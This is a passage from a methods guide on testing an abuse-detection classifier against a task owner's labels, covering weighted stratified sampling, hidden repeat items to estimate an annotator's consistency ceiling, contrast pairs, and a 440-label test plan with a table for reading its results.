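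Counting every label equally gives accuracy of 87%, precision of 0.83 and recall of 0.88. With weights, the model correctly flags an estimated 3,920 posts, wrongly flags 1,680 and misses 2,100. Accuracy rises to 96%, but precision falls to 0.70 and recall to 0.65. The unweighted figures understate the model's accuracy on natural data and greatly overstate how well it finds abuse.

The single missed post in the lowest band represents 900 posts. If the sample had contained no missed posts in that band, estimated recall would have been 0.77, and with two it would have been 0.57. Stretcu and colleagues decided against weights for this reason. It is better to label more posts in the largest band, and to treat the weighted recall as a rough estimate until then.

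*A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (Fogliato, Patil et al., 2024) compares ways of allocating labels when estimating a model's accuracy. Grouping images by how likely the model was to be right, then sampling from each group, matched the precision of simple random sampling with about a tenth as many labels on one dataset and a fifth as many on another, but needed just as many on a third dataset. Giving each group labels in proportion to its size was consistently reliable. *Neyman allocation*, which also favours groups with more variable results, sometimes did better.

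For the forum, Neyman allocation would divide the 300 labels into about 204, 87 and 9. That split suits an estimate of overall accuracy, but nine labels are too few to learn much about the top band. How many labels the method saves also depends on how well the model's confidence predicts its mistakes. If the model is confidently wrong about coded insults, the weighted estimate is still unbiased but less precise.

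### Hidden repeats

To estimate the ceiling, a project has to show annotators some items twice without telling them which ones. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, the October 2026 study of phrasing in research papers, did this with little extra work by taking 40 items from early in an annotator's order in each of two batches and repeating them later under new identifiers. One annotator gave the same label both times for 61 of 80 items (76%), and the other did so for 67 (84%). With only 80 repeats each, the difference could easily be due to chance.

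Which labels changed matters more than how many. Of the 32 changes, 22 were between "legitimate" and "unsure". On the question the researchers cared about, whether a phrase was annoying, the first annotator was consistent on 73 of the 80 repeats and the second on 78. The formula gives the first annotator a ceiling of about 95%. But this annotator called only about 9% of all items annoying, so a model that never used the label would score about 91%. For rare concepts, a project should choose extra repeats from items the annotator initially labeled positive and check how many stay positive.

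The repeats also help interpret disagreement between people. The two annotators gave the same label to 74% of items, but of the 91 items that annoyed one and the 66 that annoyed the other, only 19 annoyed both. Each annotator was more consistent with themselves than with the other, especially about what was annoying. A single model trained on their merged labels would probably match neither of them well.

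Repeating items within one batch can miss changes in an annotator's ratings between days, so some items should be repeated after a longer gap. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes repeating pairs of AI responses after a substantial delay and in reversed order, which makes it harder for annotators to answer from memory. Ratings changed by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale. The study also included pairs of identical responses to catch inattentive annotators.

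If a task involves several decisions, each needs its own repeat rate. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) compared one expert's readings of three Sumerian myths, made months apart. The expert divided the texts in much the same places but gave the segments different labels. One combined figure would have hidden that only the labelling was unstable.

### Paired examples and reasons

A model can agree with the annotator on natural posts while relying on a different feature, because the two features usually occur together. Test pairs that differ in only one of the features can expose this. If one post in each pair uses a slur and the other quotes it to condemn it, a model that flags every slur labels half of the posts correctly but never gets both posts in a pair right.

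*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) formalises this idea. A *contrast set* is a group of examples within a small distance of one original, and a model has *contrast consistency* on the set only if it labels every member correctly. This measure is demanding, since a model that labels 90% of examples correctly, with independent errors, would be consistent on 81% of pairs and 66% of sets of four. Some pairs should also change a feature that doesn't affect the correct label, such as the name of the person insulted, because otherwise a model that changes its label after every edit could do well.

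The annotator has to label both posts in the pair, because the writer may be wrong about the edit's effect. In a test, it is better to show the two posts far apart so that the first label does not influence the second.

A model can give the correct label for the wrong reason, as with the Mocha classifier that recognised "fearful" sentences by the word "sister". People also choose the same label for different reasons. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) found such differences in about 13% of a dataset where people explained their judgements of whether one sentence follows from another.

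*Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) sorts annotators' explanations into categories and calculates kappa for the reasons on items where two people gave the same label, then kappa for the labels on items where they gave the same kind of reason. A team could use this method to compare a model with an annotator. But a model's stated reason may not be what produced its answer, so the team also needs to test it by editing the item. If the model's stated reason for flagging a post is a threat, removing the threat should usually change its answer, unless the post is abusive for another reason. If the model works from a codebook, the team can run a similar check by changing the relevant rule, as in the tests of definition sensitivity.

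### A test for a small team

A test can be useful with only a few hundred labels. In the related setting of drawing statistical conclusions from annotated text, *Large Language Model Hacking* reports that even 100 human labels controlled false positives better than sophisticated corrections based on model labels. The following test takes 440 labels, or about two and a half hours at 20 seconds each. These numbers are a reasonable compromise, not an established standard.

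1. Before the loop starts, set aside 10,000 random posts that nobody will use for training, editing or discussion.
2. Once the definition has stopped changing, freeze the codebook and the model. Score the reserved posts and draw 150 at random from the low band, 100 from the middle and 50 from the high band.
3. Have a colleague write 40 pairs. In 20, the edit should change the label under the codebook, and in the other 20 it should not.
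4. Have the task owner label all 380 posts in random order without seeing the model's answers, with the members of each pair well apart.
5. At least two weeks later, hide 60 of the natural posts in another batch for the owner to label again, 40 of them from the middle band.
6. For 30 posts that the owner and the model both call abusive, have the owner choose a reason from a short list before seeing the model's.

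The team should report agreement for each band, then the weighted precision and recall. The most informative comparison is between the model's agreement with the owner in the middle band and the ceiling for that band. If the owner keeps the same label for 80% of the repeated items in that band, the ceiling is between 80% and 89%. Model agreement of 82% would then be about as good as this test can detect, while 65%, with a margin of error of about nine points, would show a real gap.

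| Result | Likely meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Middle-band agreement is near the ceiling | Any remaining gap is too small for this test to find | Stop labelling, or clarify the definition |
| Middle-band agreement is well below the ceiling | The boundaries differ | See whether the model flags too much or too little, then label or write more cases of that kind |
| The owner keeps fewer than 70% of middle-band repeats, with changes in both directions | The posts are ambiguous or the concept is unsettled | Group the hard cases and decide on rules before retraining |
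| At least seven of eight changed labels move the same way | The owner's definition has probably moved | Write down the change, relabel the affected posts and test again |
| The low band contains three or more missed posts | The model has a blind spot | Find out what the posts have in common and search for others |
| The model gets fewer than half of the 20 label-changing pairs right | It ignores a feature that matters to the owner | Add pairs of that kind to the training data |
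| Labels match but the reasons often differ | The model may be relying on a coincidence | Edit out the feature and see whether its answer changes |

Even if annotators label 150 posts from the low band and find none abusive, up to about 2% of the band could still be abusive. In the forum above, that would be 1,800 posts, nearly half as many as the model correctly flags.

If the team revises the codebook or retrains the model after studying these results, the same posts are no longer a fair test. The next test should use new posts from the reserved set, so that set should contain far more than the 300 used in the first test.
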